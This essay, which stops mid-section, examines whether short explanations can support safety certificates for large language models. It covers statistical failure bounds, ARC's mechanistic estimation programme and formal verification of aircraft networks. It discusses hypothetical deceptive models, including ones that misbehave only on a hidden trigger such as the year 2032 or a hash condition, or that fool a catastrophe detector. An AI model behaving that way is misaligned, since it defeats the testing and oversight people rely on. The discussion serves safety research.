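# Whether short explanations suffice for safety certification of large models

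## What a safety certificate claims and what counts as a short explanation

A safety certificate for an AI model is a claim that the model lacks some dangerous behaviour, backed by reasons an outsider can check. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Nobody writes down the rules such a model follows, so an inspector cannot confirm that the rules are safe by reading the code.

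Instead, developers mostly test the model by giving it prompts and examining its outputs. Testing works much better for finding a dangerous capability than for ruling one out. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts verifying an absence among the tasks that call for looking inside the network. The paper is about mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's weights and internal states how it computes its outputs.

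People who hope to certify models by explaining them disagree about how much they would have to explain. Some think they must account for everything the model does, since the danger could lie in any part they leave out. Others think it is enough to explain briefly why one particular behaviour cannot occur, however little anyone understands the rest. Others, more modestly, would use explanations as one support among several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

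### Stating the property

A safety certificate needs a property, meaning a precise statement about the model's behaviour on a stated set or distribution of inputs. "The model is safe" is too imprecise to certify. "The model never outputs X on any prompt of up to a thousand tokens" is a property, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative guarantees for AI systems based on a specification of this kind, a model of the world in which to express it, and a verifier that checks the system against it.

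The property is hard to write down precisely. "Never explains how to make a nerve agent" becomes a property only once someone has defined which texts count as an explanation, and a flawless proof based on a bad definition certifies the wrong thing. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists adequate definitions among four conditions on which any proof of safety depends, along with the soundness of the program that checks the proof. This problem affects both long and short explanations, so the property can be taken as given in the dispute about length.

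### Three strengths of claim

The strongest claim a certificate can make is that the property holds on every input. Logicians call this a Π₁ statement, meaning one of the form "for all x, some checkable condition holds". A single counterexample refutes it, but tests can't establish it unless they cover every input, and there are too many inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just twenty tokens. Establishing the claim therefore requires a proof, which may not exist even for a safe program. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that some true Π₁ statements have no proof in the formal theory being used.

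A weaker claim is that failures are rarer than some stated probability. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models statistically, gives the example of a model whose responses are safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm. A claim of this kind may be the strongest that is true of language models. A language model ordinarily gives every token in its vocabulary some probability and draws the next one at random, so almost any text has some chance of being generated. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out formal bounds on the chance of a harmful output, notes that this chance is rarely exactly zero.

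The weakest claim is that tests turned up no failure. Taken literally it is a fact about the tests. A piece of statistics called the rule of three turns it into a claim about the model. If the model fails at rate p, one independent test passes with probability 1 − p, and N of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Now ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a clean run:

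(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/N. So if N independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who reported zero complications to use this rule. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The upper limits on the rates of these complications ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

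The problem is worse for language models because people use them so much. A thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million daily queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, for which the rule would require three billion.

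The bound also covers only the distribution from which the tests came, which includes how the model picks its outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding), it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording of a request could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

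Better statistical methods can get more information from a limited number of tests. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimate is unbiased and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test set to the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. These results should help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they are still estimates. The extrapolation also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and malicious users deliberately try to violate that assumption.

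Certificates of different strengths can support different conclusions about the same system, so readers learn very little from hearing only that a system has one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined guardrail classifiers, models that screen text for harmful content, and found regions of guaranteed failure even in classifiers that resisted attacks well in tests. A probabilistic certificate for the same classifiers was more favourable. It covered 90% of the modelled distribution of harmful inputs for a classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one built on BERT. With a more pessimistic decision threshold, the BERT figure rose to 100%.

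### Three lengths

"Short", like "safe", is ambiguous. It could refer to the length of the property's statement, the length of the explanation, or the amount of computation needed to confirm the property given the explanation. An explanation here is a description of a model's internal structure from which one can derive a claim about the model's behaviour.

A check can be short to describe but too long to carry out. The recipe "run the model on every input and count the failures" fits on one line and works for any model, but no computer could ever finish it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explicitly separate the description from the computation in their proofs about very small networks. Each proof consists of an argument that a certain computation on the weights always yields a valid bound, plus the record of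 running that computation on a particular model. The argument is tiny compared with the weights, so they count only the record as the proof's length. By that measure, an idea that is easy to explain may still require an impossibly long proof.

At its most ambitious, explaining everything means giving a full behavioural compression, a description shorter than the model that reproduces, at least approximately, everything the model does. Whether such a description exists is a separate question from whether there is a short proof about one dangerous property, and a toy case shows how much the answers can differ.

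### A model that stores a million answers

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to a million questions, each picked at random from 1,024 options, so that no answer helps predict another. Specifying each answer takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a full description of the model's behaviour needs about 10 million bits. Almost no table of such answers has a description more than a few bits shorter than the table itself, because there are far more possible tables than short descriptions. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ tables can be shortened by even 100 bits.

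Now take the property "never gives answer 517". Suppose the network's last layer works in the usual way: it computes a score for each option as a weighted sum of the incoming signals plus a constant, and the model gives the option with the highest score. Suppose also that option 517 has exactly the same weights as option 12, with a constant that is lower by 20. Then, whatever the question,

score(517) = score(12) − 20

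and 517 never comes out on top. That is the entire proof. Checking it means comparing two rows of numbers. The 10 million bits never enter into it, and the result covers questions outside the million as well.

Without that layer, somebody has to check every entry. If a checker skips one, another table could match this one everywhere she looked and have 517 in the entry she skipped. The explanation is still a single line ("it is a lookup table, so read it"), but the check now takes a million steps. Checking a random sample supports only the weaker kind of claim: 3,000 clean entries bound the rate at 0.1%, so the table could still contain up to a thousand forbidden answers. The property also reveals little about the table. Knowing that 517 never appears cuts the options from 1,024 to 1,023 per question, which shortens the full description by about 1,400 bits out of 10 million. A computer can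 easily do a million look-ups, but with a real model the entries are prompts, and there are 10⁹⁴ or more of them.

Something like the protective layer exists in real networks. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for tokens that the output layer can never rank first, whatever input it receives. A token can be blocked this way even without an exact twin. If its weights are a weighted average of other tokens' weights, then (leaving the constants aside) its score is the same average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. To handle the constants, the researchers used a linear programme, a standard optimisation method, which either finds an input that puts the token first or proves that none exists. They assumed that no input value exceeds 100 in size.

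Of the 150 public models tested, 13 had such tokens. All 13 were translation models, and none of the seven language models had any. The tokens were mostly rare fragments whose absence would matter little. So the short proof is possible, but training is unlikely to make it apply to a dangerous word by chance. A designer might arrange this deliberately. Even then, most behaviours that worry people involve more than a single token, and a model that can't produce one word can usually produce another with the same meaning.

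The proof that the model never picks option 517 also assumes greedy decoding. If the model instead samples its answer, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the score, option 517 can come up. We can then prove from the same two rows of numbers only that its chance is at most 1/(1 + e²⁰), about two in a billion, on any question.

### What an explanation is made of

Explanations of real networks refer to activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes on when a model processes an input. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

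A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that predicts the presence of the concept and changes the related behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. A circuit is a set of components or features in the model, together with the connections between them, that contributes to some behaviour. A typical explanation describes a circuit and the features that pass through it.

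Such descriptions are often incomplete, as Barez and colleagues warn. An analysis may find one real pathway to a behaviour and miss others that also produce it. The remainder is whatever part of the computation an explanation leaves out.

### The remainder inequality

Let s(x) be a danger score: a number that measures how close the model comes to the forbidden behaviour on input x, such that the behaviour cannot occur while s(x) stays below a threshold t. The residual stream is a sum, so a score that is a weighted sum of its entries splits into contributions from the individual components, if one sets aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. One can then group the contributions into an explained part e and a remainder r:

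s(x) = e(x) + r(x)

The model is safe if there is some margin d for which

e(x) ≤ t − d and |r(x)| < d, for every x covered.

Adding the two bounds gives s(x) < t. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the explained part never exceeds 0.6, the rest of the model can stay unexplained as long as it always contributes less than 0.4. This holds however large the rest is, even if it contains 99% of the weights.

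In the stored-answers model, the danger score can be defined as the score of option 517 minus the score of option 12, with a threshold of 0. The explained part is −20. The million stored answers affect both options equally, so they cancel without anyone having to understand them, and the remainder is exactly zero. Without the twin rows, each stored answer contributes its own arbitrary amount, and the only general way to bound the contributions is to look at all of them.

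A real model will usually fall somewhere in between. Its explained components read from the same residual stream that the unexplained ones write to, so the bound on e(x) has to hold whatever the unexplained ones write. Small contributions also add up. If a thousand unexplained components each contribute at most 0.01, the total could reach 10, far more than a margin of 0.4. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically only about 0.3, which is within the margin. But a proof has to allow for the worst case unless something rules it out, so Gross and colleagues set the unexplained parts of their networks to the most damaging values. Measuring r(x) on a sample of inputs would give a much smaller d, but the certificate would then be only as strong as the sample, however rigorous the bound on e(x).

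The dispute is whether anyone can bound d without explaining r. People doubt this for three reasons. The first is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, so that a reading of one feature picks up traces of many others. The second is that models memorise a great many facts from their data, and these facts, like the million answers, have no further explanation inside the model. The third is non-modularity. The computation behind a behaviour may be spread across the whole network, which would leave no obvious way to divide s(x) into e(x) and r(x).

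## The view that the whole model must be accounted for

Some researchers think nobody can bound the remainder without understanding it, which means accounting for the whole model. They worry about behaviour that depends on a rare condition. The part of the network that recognises the condition could be anywhere, and it may have no measurable effect until the condition arises.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that works out the current year from whatever it reads and behaves well unless the year is 2032. Testers can forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model may notice inconsistencies in them and respond as it would to any other test. In that case, the r(x) of the remainder inequality stays close to zero on every input the testers write, then exceeds the margin on the first genuine newspaper from 2032. A harder case involves a cryptographic hash function,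 which is quick to compute but hard to run backwards. A model could misbehave only on inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, and even testers who knew this trigger couldn't produce an input that sets it off.

Clearing the components one at a time does not help either, as Michael Winer argues in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). No single neuron can be deceptive, and deception would lie in how the neurons interact, so an inspector who examined each neuron separately would pass a deceptive network. Winer therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are individually harmless and cannot "conspire" with one another.

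This argument is convincing against bounds measured on samples but weaker against bounds derived from the weights. The twin rows in the stored-answers model, for example, ruled out option 517 on every input, including those with hidden triggers. So the view also has to assume that large trained models seldom have such a choke point between their unexplained parts and the behaviours people fear. Nobody has shown this in general, though it is consistent with Grivas and colleagues finding no blocked tokens in the language models they tested.

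People who accept the premise disagree about whether a person must be able to use the account. Some want a description that a person can read, or at least verify as ordinary code. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI systems with human intentions, would accept one that only an algorithm can use.

### An account that people can read

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues, 2022) proposes listing all of a model's features. The claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone is about everything inside the model. A complete list would let an inspector make that claim after checking that no feature on it produces deliberate deception.

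The useful claim would be that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user. The absence of a "deception" feature isn't quite what she would be looking for, as the same researchers acknowledge, because a model that can follow a novel about a con man has to represent deception somehow. To support the useful claim, she needs complete lists of both the features and the connections between them.

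Researchers haven't come close to a complete list of a model's features. In 2023 they had some success using a second network to extract features from a very small model with 512 neurons. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that the method worked poorly on real language models. Different teams that mapped the same model found different features. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If the list depends on which team compiles it, it can't support a statement about everything in the model.

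Optimism grew in the autumn of 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claimed that the field had misread its early evidence and that networks are much more legible than most researchers believe. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Some people at OpenAI called the work a turning point in the history of science, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was fine. *I Can See Everything*, which collects these reactions, takes a position between them and warns that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% that people had set beside it.

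If the estimate holds up, it makes a readable account look much more feasible, though it does not yet provide one. Knowing each neuron's main function still leaves much to learn about what the neurons do together, which was Winer's worry. Anyone who believes the unexplained part may be dangerous will also want to know about the remaining 10%.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed extracting programs instead of features. A network would learn a task through training, and automated interpretability tools would then turn what it had learned into conventional code. An AI system could search for a proof that the code meets a specification. The proof might be very long, but a small, trusted program could check it, so nobody would have to trust the system that found it. If the extracted code then replaces the network, there is no unexplained part of the network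 left to bound.

This has worked on a small scale. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automatically converted small recurrent networks into Python programs, succeeding on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. But short programs exist for these tasks, and the proposal requires compressing nearly all of a model's behaviour into a program. It's far from clear that a language model can be compressed this way, not least because any program that matched it would also have to contain the facts it has memorised.

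By late 2025 much of the field had turned away from this kind of project. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Within days, Gao defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that knowing the mechanism matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be either well-meaning or only pretending to be. He also thought the field was making measurable progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. As part of that work, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had trained small transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, which left circuits small enough for people to follow. They had not managed to keep such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.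 A more readable sparse model also does not help a developer who wants to certify a different, existing model.

### An account for an algorithm to use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that the structures inside neural networks will generally be too complex for anyone to understand in full. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation written in some formal language, which may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use this explanation to estimate how the network behaves. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for.

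Such an explanation is therefore not short, and it need not be a compression either. A second program, the catastrophe detector C, makes it useful for safety. The model M turns an input x into an output, and C labels the output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. ARC suggests that C could be a system of language models that carefully checks whether M has done anything suspicious. If the inputs come from a distribution D, the average value of C(M(x)) is the probability of a catastrophe on D.

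The detector reduces everything in the model to one number, and "this number is below one in a billion" is a property in the sense used here. Nobody has to locate a dangerous feature first. Any mechanism that makes catastrophes more likely affects the number, so an explanation that omits the mechanism will get the number wrong. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) illustrates this with a chess program that sometimes throws games. The word "trying" would not appear in the results, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in exactly those positions where the program doesn't try, because the explanation has to include whatever causes it to lose. Similarly, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when an AI takeover attempt begins.

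ARC would use the number for training as well as for inspection. One process would adjust D to make catastrophes more likely while another adjusted M to make them less likely. Running C on everything M does after release wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because C may be much slower than M.

One obvious difficulty is that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. Even a perfect estimate would then certify only that the detector rarely fires. ARC hopes to catch such cases by flagging outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason, an idea it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer admits that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

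The other difficulty is estimating a probability far too small to measure by sampling, which ARC calls low probability estimation. Good estimates would make the 2032 problem easier. A tester who can't write one convincing newspaper from the future could randomise the details she doesn't know, such as the name of the president. Almost every forgery would still be unconvincing, and sampling would probably never produce a convincing one. But an algorithm that analyses the weights might find, in Hilton's example, three neurons that each detect one detail, and determine that something bad happens if all three fire together.

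ARC works through a similar case with numbers. Suppose an inspection of the detector shows that it outputs 1 only if three conditions hold at once. Suppose also that each condition holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. Then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million, or fewer if we understand what makes each condition hold.

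This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause produces all three together, the probability of catastrophe could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Each condition alone would still hold for one input in a million, so three million samples would not reveal the problem. In this example the remainder is whatever might link the three conditions, and anyone relying on the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ has to be sure that no part of the model links them. This is probably the clearest reason for ARC to insist on accounting for all of the structure.

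### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its progress against random sampling. If someone runs a model on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. With N = 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, this error is ε² times the variance. ARC conjectures that an algorithm that analyzes the weights can always do as well with about the same amount of computation, provided it has the right explanation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

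In the full statement, M is an architecture, θ is a setting of its weights, and the detector is already part of M. The model takes a random input x and a second input c, the context. The principle holds that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the length of θ, and for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the model.
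2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))], where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs.
3. G is mechanistic.

The context c prevents the explanation π from simply containing the answer. In ARC's first attempt at a statement, the model's only input was x, so π could consist of the correct answer and G could repeat it. With a context, π is fixed before c is drawn at random, and the answer can differ for every c, so a table of all the answers would usually be far too long. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because a context might encode an arbitrary program, and G cannot be expected to predict the worst possible program when π can contain no hint about it.

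*Competing with sampling* acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, G has to deduce its estimate from the model's structure, without assuming that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose a model's inputs are strings of n bits, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. G then runs the model on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. G has to estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has examined only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs and found no reason for the others to resemble them. Even if the model outputs 1 on every input, G can give 1 as its estimate only if π contains the reason.

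This restriction answers the problem of the 2032 model, because it forbids inferring good behaviour elsewhere from good behaviour in tests. The estimate is still not a proof, because ARC's explanations are heuristic and treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation. Winer's example is whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator could assume that each case occurs half the time and that different numbers are unrelated, then correct its answer for any numbers it has checked. Nobody has proved that the numbers are unrelated. ARC holds that if such an assumption fails, there must be a reason, which someone could add to the explanation.

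Even on this view, some things stay unexplained. ARC describes a circuit that depends on only ten of its input bits and, purely by chance, outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations. An explanation of the circuit should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but nothing explains the 49%, so G has to find it by trying the combinations. With time to try just 512, G would do only slightly better than a sampler, which is why ARC claims in general only to match sampling. Christiano makes the same distinction. He wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but he thinks its behaviour also contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which an algorithm can handle only by using more computation.

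Merely matching the accuracy of sampling would be of little use for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability p, an estimate of zero has a squared error of p², while sampling with N inputs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The estimate of zero is therefore more accurate whenever p is below about 1/N, and it would satisfy the accuracy condition without anyone looking at the model. ARC is counting on a mechanistic method that can match sampling on every possible network, including those with no structure, to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which are highly structured. It may well do so, but that does not follow from the principle.

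An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In a second version of ARC's principle, an explaining algorithm tracks the model's training and builds π as it proceeds, in time at most proportional to the training time. If this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider it well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

An inspector may have to watch the network being trained. Winer writes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. An inspector given only the finished weights of such a network would learn nothing more from them, however long an explanation she would accept. Ordinary training presumably doesn't scramble networks this thoroughly, but a method that has to work in the worst case can't rely on that.

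The principle's most awkward feature for certification is that G doesn't have to check whether π is true. Suppose a training procedure tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one that behaves most strangely. Someone who watched could record that the network was highly atypical, but might have no short way to prove it to anyone else. ARC considered letting G verify such claims, found that this could multiply G's running time by the number of weights (billions for a large model), and decided to do without verification. The guarantee would then cover the average over random training runs and random contexts, and an outside inspector would have to trust the record of the training or repeat the training.

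### Random networks

ARC's best result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs come from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights.

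Their algorithm tracks the whole distribution of inputs through the layers, without running the network on any individual input. It describes the distribution with summary statistics called cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly. When the network multiplies by a matrix of weights, the algorithm updates the cumulants with a simple formula. When the network applies its nonlinear function, which in the main experiments replaces negative numbers with zero, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants using a polynomial that approximates the function well for bell-shaped data. At the last layer, it returns the mean.

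The method can't track every cumulant, so it stops at some order K. This loses little in a wide network, because each neuron adds up many weakly related signals and the total is close to a bell curve. At fixed depth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of width n, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², a factor of n longer, because it needs 1/ε² runs of the network at about n² operations each. The proof assumes that the depth stays fixed as the width grows, that the nonlinear functions are polynomials, and that the target error is small (ε² at most of order 1/n²). The guarantee covers the average over random weights, so the error on a particular network could still be large.

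The experiments used networks of realistic width, up to 256 neurons per layer, with the usual nonlinear function. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) mentions in a footnote that they often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

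The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the end of the network so that it outputs 1 if a certain value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. Sampling with that budget gives little information about events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, or roughly two in a million. It remained better than every rival method down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, or about two in a hundred million.

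The algorithm's main weakness is depth. Its advantage over sampling was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers and between ten and a hundredfold with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If they are right, depth matters only relative to width.

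*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited anyone to find better algorithms for the same task in a public contest, beginning with networks 256 neurons wide and eight hidden layers deep. The first full phase used networks 32 layers deep at the same width, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), a post by AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest with ARC. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep so that methods based on cumulants could compete. This cuts the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's successful experiments with four layers, though the organisers still expect depth to cause difficulty. The contest so far suggests that mechanistic estimation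 beats sampling on shallow, wide random networks, but that nobody has yet found a purely mechanistic method that clearly beats it on deep, narrow ones.

### Trained networks

A certificate would have to cover a trained model, and ARC has no comparable result for trained models. Its algorithm starts from a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it. The more complicated departures it drops are small in a random network, for statistical reasons, but training can make a particular one very important. The algorithm would still drop it along with thousands that don't matter, so it could miss the mechanism that recognises the year 2032.

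ARC would like to give the algorithm advice about which departures to track, and to update that advice at each step of training. It compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network begins as one, and the rule for updating the advice would be the inductive step. Nobody has found that rule. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from some more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks would apply again. Winer calls much of this half-baked. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and he says that continued failure to find one it does would be "a huge red flag".

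ARC's attempts in this direction have been modest. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. ARC has also reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained.

An earlier experiment did use trained language models, though tiny ones with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. Hilton describes how he and Gabriel Wu picked a random token, such as "tree", and counted it as a catastrophe when the model ranked that token first. The probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the model's internals split the activations of the final hidden layer into two parts, assumed the parts were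 independent, and recombined them in every possible pairing, which turned n runs into n² imaginary ones.

In the one trial on language models, ARC's method beat plain sampling but lost to two methods that treat the model more or less as a black box. Those two search for inputs on which the event is more likely, then correct the estimate to account for the search. The result is weak evidence of how far ARC's approach could go, because the method tested used only the last layer.

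Real inputs raise a further problem, because ARC's theorems assume a distribution that someone can write down, whereas a chatbot receives whatever its users type. Analysing the weights will not show how often people ask for homework help. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples and about the model from its weights. Training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. The distinction seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for people who optimise their prompts to break the model.

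### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and set out the bets its plan depends on. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When simulated billiard balls drift towards one side of the table, or a search algorithm succeeds 99% of the time when a simple analysis predicts 1%, people have almost always worked out why. He thinks a neural network is similar but much more complicated. He can give a language model randomly generated maths problems and measure how many it solves, but he can't yet predict the figure from the weights. He considers it "very likely" that such a prediction is possible in principle.

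The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered and reliably explained thousands of patterns by hand. Training discovers far more complex patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could discover their explanations. Christiano puts this at less than 50-50. The mathematical record is encouraging, but it consists of patterns simple enough for a person to notice. As patterns grow more complex, explaining them may become harder faster than finding them does.

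He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, including finding explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He thinks the work is still worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

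Christiano also likes the more traditional attempts to explain networks completely, though he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed and admits that he is biased. In the comments on his post, he wrote that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks as exhaustively as it wants, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

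## The view that one dangerous property needs only a short explanation

If ARC's approach fails, certification may still be possible, because a certificate doesn't have to cover everything a model does. For example, you can prove that a pocket calculator will never display a sentence in Chinese without knowing how it calculates logarithms, because its display can't form the characters. Some people hope that a similar argument could certify a large model while leaving most of it unexplained.

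### The argument

A certificate concerns a few stated properties, and most of what a language model computes has little to do with any one of them. The model's knowledge of French verbs presumably makes no difference to whether it will send a copy of its own weights to a stranger. An explanation therefore only has to cover the components that can push the danger score s(x) towards its threshold. A crude bound is enough for the remainder, because showing that it stays within the margin of the remainder inequality requires a much weaker claim than describing what it does on every input.

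The inspector can also choose which part of the behaviour to rule out. To send its weights to a stranger, a model would have to notice an opportunity, form a plan and write the necessary commands. Proving that any one of these can't happen is enough, so she can pick whichever is easiest to prove. The best target might be as simple as the direction in a model's activations that seems to govern whether it refuses a request.

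The claim that most of the model has little to do with the property is doubtful. The ability to plan serves both harmless and harmful behaviour, so the inspector can't set it aside as irrelevant. A certificate also can't rest on a presumption, so someone has to derive the bound from the weights, and a short explanation is only useful if that derivation is practical.

### Aircraft networks that nobody explained

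Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs meet their specifications, offers a precedent. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers explored replacing with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

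Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or carrying on because the aircraft is "clear of conflict". Each network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad recommendation between the tested points.

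Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. One is that, in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". For each property, their program, Reluplex, searched for an input that would violate it. If the search covers every possibility and finds no such input, the property holds.

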